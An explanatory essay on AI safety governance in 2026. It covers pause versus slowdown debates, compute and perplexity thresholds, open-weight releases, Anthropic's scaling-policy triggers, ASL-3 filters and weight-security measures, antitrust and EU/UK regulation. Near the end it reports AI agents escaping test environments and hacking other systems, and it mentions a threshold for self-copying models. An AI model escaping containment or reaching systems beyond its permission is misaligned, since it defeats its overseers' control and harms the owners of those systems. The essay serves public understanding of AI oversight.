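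Amodei wants developers to slow down rather than stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A pause may also delay progress by less than its length, because chips and training methods can keep improving and developers might make up some of the lost time when they resume. Similarly, an epidemic can spread as fast as before once a brief lockdown ends.

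One advantage of limiting computing power is that officials can count chips more easily than they can measure dangerous abilities. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, although crossing this threshold brings extra duties rather than a ban. Reuel and Undheim expect developers to train models to just below the threshold, and they point out that better methods could produce advanced abilities with less computing power. If methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years 10^25 calculations would achieve what had once taken eight times as many. Officials would have to keep lowering a limit to hold AI ability constant. Reuel and Undheim also criticize the Act for having no provision for revising its threshold, but the final text lets the European Commission change it.

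OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed industry-wide limits based on a different measure, perplexity (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower figure means better predictions. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10. A limit on perplexity would not loosen as methods improved, because a more efficient developer would reach it sooner.

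But companies can also make a model more capable after it has learned to predict text. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model much further on practical tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. The model's score on Moonshot's own hacking test rose from 33.3% to 81%. A limit on the perplexity of the original model would probably have missed this increase. Pachocki's limits would be based only partly on perplexity, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), so other tests might have detected it.

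### Open weights cannot be recalled

Moonshot offered the improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, through its own apps from 23 October 2026. It published the weights on 4 November, as Sebastian Raschka notes in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without asking the developer. Moonshot could still have withdrawn the model during the 12 days before it published the weights, but it has no way to delete the copies people have downloaded since.

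Before publication, the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data as a precaution. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that a version trained with this material solved 90.5% of the tasks in the hacking test. Removing the material doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3. People with the weights can also train the model on similar material, which may restore some of the missing skill.

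Moonshot's restraint may have made little difference to attackers, who had an alternative. Moonshot reports that V4.1-Flash, an open model from its Chinese rival DeepSeek, scored 85.7% on the same test. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, points out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures before it published the weights. Outsiders can now test the released model, but not the more dangerous version that Moonshot used for comparison.

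Open weights also have benefits. Researchers can examine the model closely, and users do not depend on a company that might raise its prices or cut off their access. If every developer kept its best models private, a few companies would have much more power. Governments have these reasons not to ban open weights in general, but publishing a particular model deserves more care than most decisions because nobody can reverse it.

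Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being dangerous and a three-month test would show whether it is. Postponing publication is worthwhile if publishing a dangerous model would do more than ten times as much harm as the delay. If the developer publishes first, people can only use the test to learn what they need to defend themselves against. A government that waits for evidence before deciding whether to regulate may lose that choice because a developer publishes in the meantime. When the British cybersecurity agency reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks in November 2026, the attackers had already downloaded their models, and no new law could have taken those copies away.

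### How a trigger works

Companies have tried to avoid acting too early or too late by deciding in advance what would make them act. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It was based on an "if-then" commitment that required the company to introduce stricter safeguards if a model gained a certain dangerous ability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, counts 11 companies that have followed Anthropic. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on these frameworks.

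Anthropic's rules on chemical and biological weapons show the five parts of such a trigger:

1. The capability threshold describes the dangerous ability. In the 2026 policy, a model crosses it by significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe.
2. The test shows whether a model has that ability. Anthropic uses quick tests of biological knowledge and has also supported a long trial in a working laboratory.
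3. The required response is a set of safeguards. They include filters that block dangerous questions and answers, and security measures against theft of the weights.
4. A named person or body decides. At Anthropic, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to develop or release a model, and the board approves changes to the policy.
5. A further condition ends the response. Anthropic may remove the safeguards if it concludes that the model is below the threshold.

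SAGE's March 2020 trigger of about 100 intensive care cases was much simpler to apply than a test of whether an AI model gives "significant" help with a weapon. Hospitals could count those patients, but deciding whether help is significant takes judgement.

A threshold also has to leave enough time to respond. Anthropic's first policy required a full assessment at least every three months, but in October 2024 the company extended this to six because frequent testing had left too little time for thorough work. If a dangerous ability grew as fast as time horizons and new safeguards took three months to build, the ability could grow more than fourfold between the last reassuring test and the day the safeguards were ready. The company would therefore have to set the threshold at less than a quarter of the dangerous level. Its first policy required a margin equivalent to a sixfold increase in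 computing power, but the company dropped that figure in the same revision because testing was not advanced enough to show how large the margin should be.

That revision also downgraded a threshold for models that could copy themselves and keep running without human help. Reaching it would now prompt more tests instead of stricter safeguards, because Anthropic no longer thought the level of ability it had first considered was dangerous enough to require them. The company may well have learned something, just as governments learned in 2021 that vaccination had made old infection limits too strict. But a company that revises its own threshold benefits financially from deciding that the old one was too cautious.

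### Stricter safeguards in May 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not established that the model crossed the threshold for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it could not rule this out, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* reports. So the company applied its stricter safeguards, which it calls ASL-3.

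Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes filters that check users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of information about such weapons. More than 100 security measures protect the model's weights. One of them limits how fast data can leave the company's systems, which makes the weights slow to steal because they are so large. If they filled a terabyte and data could leave at only one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than 11 days to copy them, and the company might notice in that time.

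The filters needed a moderate amount of extra computing power and sometimes blocked harmless questions. Customers still got the model when it was released, so a false alarm would have done far less harm than an unnecessary lockdown or a pause in training. When Anthropic launched its previous model, it had judged that the safeguards were not yet necessary but might soon be, and it used the time to develop them.

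This measure was reversible in principle, because Anthropic said it might remove or adjust the safeguards if Claude Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. But it never became clear whether the model was below it. Anthropic (2026) says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high either. The laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time they finished. The company has kept the safeguards and promised to maintain them. A lasting precaution is easy to accept when the burden is this small, but a pause in training that nobody had enough evidence to end would be much harder to justify.

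### Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

Anthropic's original policy said it would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The company withdrew that commitment in February 2026. Its new policy separates the steps it will take whatever its competitors do from more ambitious ones it recommends for the whole industry.

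Anthropic's main reason was that the overall risk depends on what every developer does. If careful companies stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest safeguards determine how fast AI advances, and the careful ones can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade others to act. But its test results were ambiguous, which weakened its case, and governments were more interested in competitiveness. A single company may also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a RAND report that calls security against top-priority operations by the most capable states "currently not possible".

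According to Williams and Freund, another reason was that the old policy discouraged honesty. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work, which gave the company an incentive not to do so. Any threshold that triggers a drastic response has this problem. WHO's emergency committee hesitated over a similar all-or-nothing choice in January 2020.

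Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Some conclude that voluntary commitments from AI companies are worthless. Williams and Freund, whose own first reaction was negative, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown governments that the company took the danger seriously. Publishing a report that the risk is too high, while defending the release, will not have the same effect. They also fear that other companies will use the decision as an excuse to weaken their own promises, and argue that a company that blames a collective problem should campaign harder for regulation to solve it.

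Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view Anthropic's new policy more favourably. The old policy let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, and they had doubted that the company would ever pause. Anthropic also kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports. They prefer an honest statement of what a company will do to a promise it will not keep, although they note that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

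The 2026 policy keeps two conditional promises to delay a highly capable model. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It will also delay if every competitor at that level has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when safety is most likely to suffer. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but this is not a commitment that outsiders can hold it to.

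### A voluntary slowdown

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and that this period might grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh's *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

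A 14-day wait leaves time for little more than one run of METR's time horizon test. It also slows research only modestly. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 75 days, roughly the gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and its successor, and cannot start on the next one without the new model's help. A 14-day wait per model would slow progress by 16%, while the wait that Amodei wants written into law would slow it by 44 to 55%. The true effect would be smaller because researchers and older models keep working during the wait.

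Anthropic's share price was up about 8% in early trading on the day its slowdown was announced, although one morning's trading is weak evidence of the long-term cost. A delay is also easier for a leading company than for others. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and he asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. If a law slowed every developer equally, Anthropic would keep its lead.

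Amodei of Anthropic thinks a leading company has more influence over its competitors' safety practices, but he accepts that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this is a bad trade because Anthropic pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI in return for safety standards he considers far too low.

### Who gains by moving first?

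New Zealand's early lockdown in 2020 protected its people even though other countries acted late. The country bore the burden of the lockdown and, because its borders were closed, received most of the benefit. An AI company that pauses alone bears the burden without receiving most of the benefit, because it is still exposed to risks from companies that continue.

Suppose the leading company is two months ahead of the next and stops training for six months. The second company overtakes its best model after two months, so the pause delays the most advanced AI by only two months and leaves the company that paused four months behind. Pausing can also be against the company's financial interest. If a delay costs the company $10 billion and spares the world $100 billion of expected damage, but the company would have suffered only 1% of that damage, it spends $10 billion to save itself $1 billion.

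Moving first works better when a company improves the safeguards on its own model, because this reduces the danger from that model whatever competitors do, and they may copy the improvement. Anthropic says some other companies now use filters like its own against biological weapons. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. A competitor gives up relatively little by copying a filter, but would give up six months of progress by matching a six-month pause.

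Companies could solve this problem by slowing down together, but competition law makes that risky. On 18 September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

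The subscribers' concern is reasonable, since companies that agree to release fewer products may be able to charge more for them. A government can avoid this problem by setting the limit itself. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want American federal law to set minimum standards that states can exceed, and to leave companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness.

Regulators in a large market can act before the rest of the world does. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). These powers also cover foreign companies that sell in Europe, so a developer cannot avoid them by moving its offices abroad. The Commission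 can lift a restriction on sales once the company has fixed the problem.

The EU may have less power over models that companies don't release. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations into Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). If they are right, a company that withheld a dangerous model from the public could also place it outside the Commission's powers.

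Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants a wider agreement. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026) reports that Burnham has indicated these principles should come before a British AI law.

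That order makes sense for a limit on the pace of AI development, because developers elsewhere could overtake those in a country that slowed down alone. It makes less sense for incident reporting, which Britain could require of any company that sells AI there. Britain's governments lost time in early 2020 by waiting for others to act. Britain can also fix the weaknesses in its own software before the G20 agrees on anything, and most of the benefit would go to Britain.
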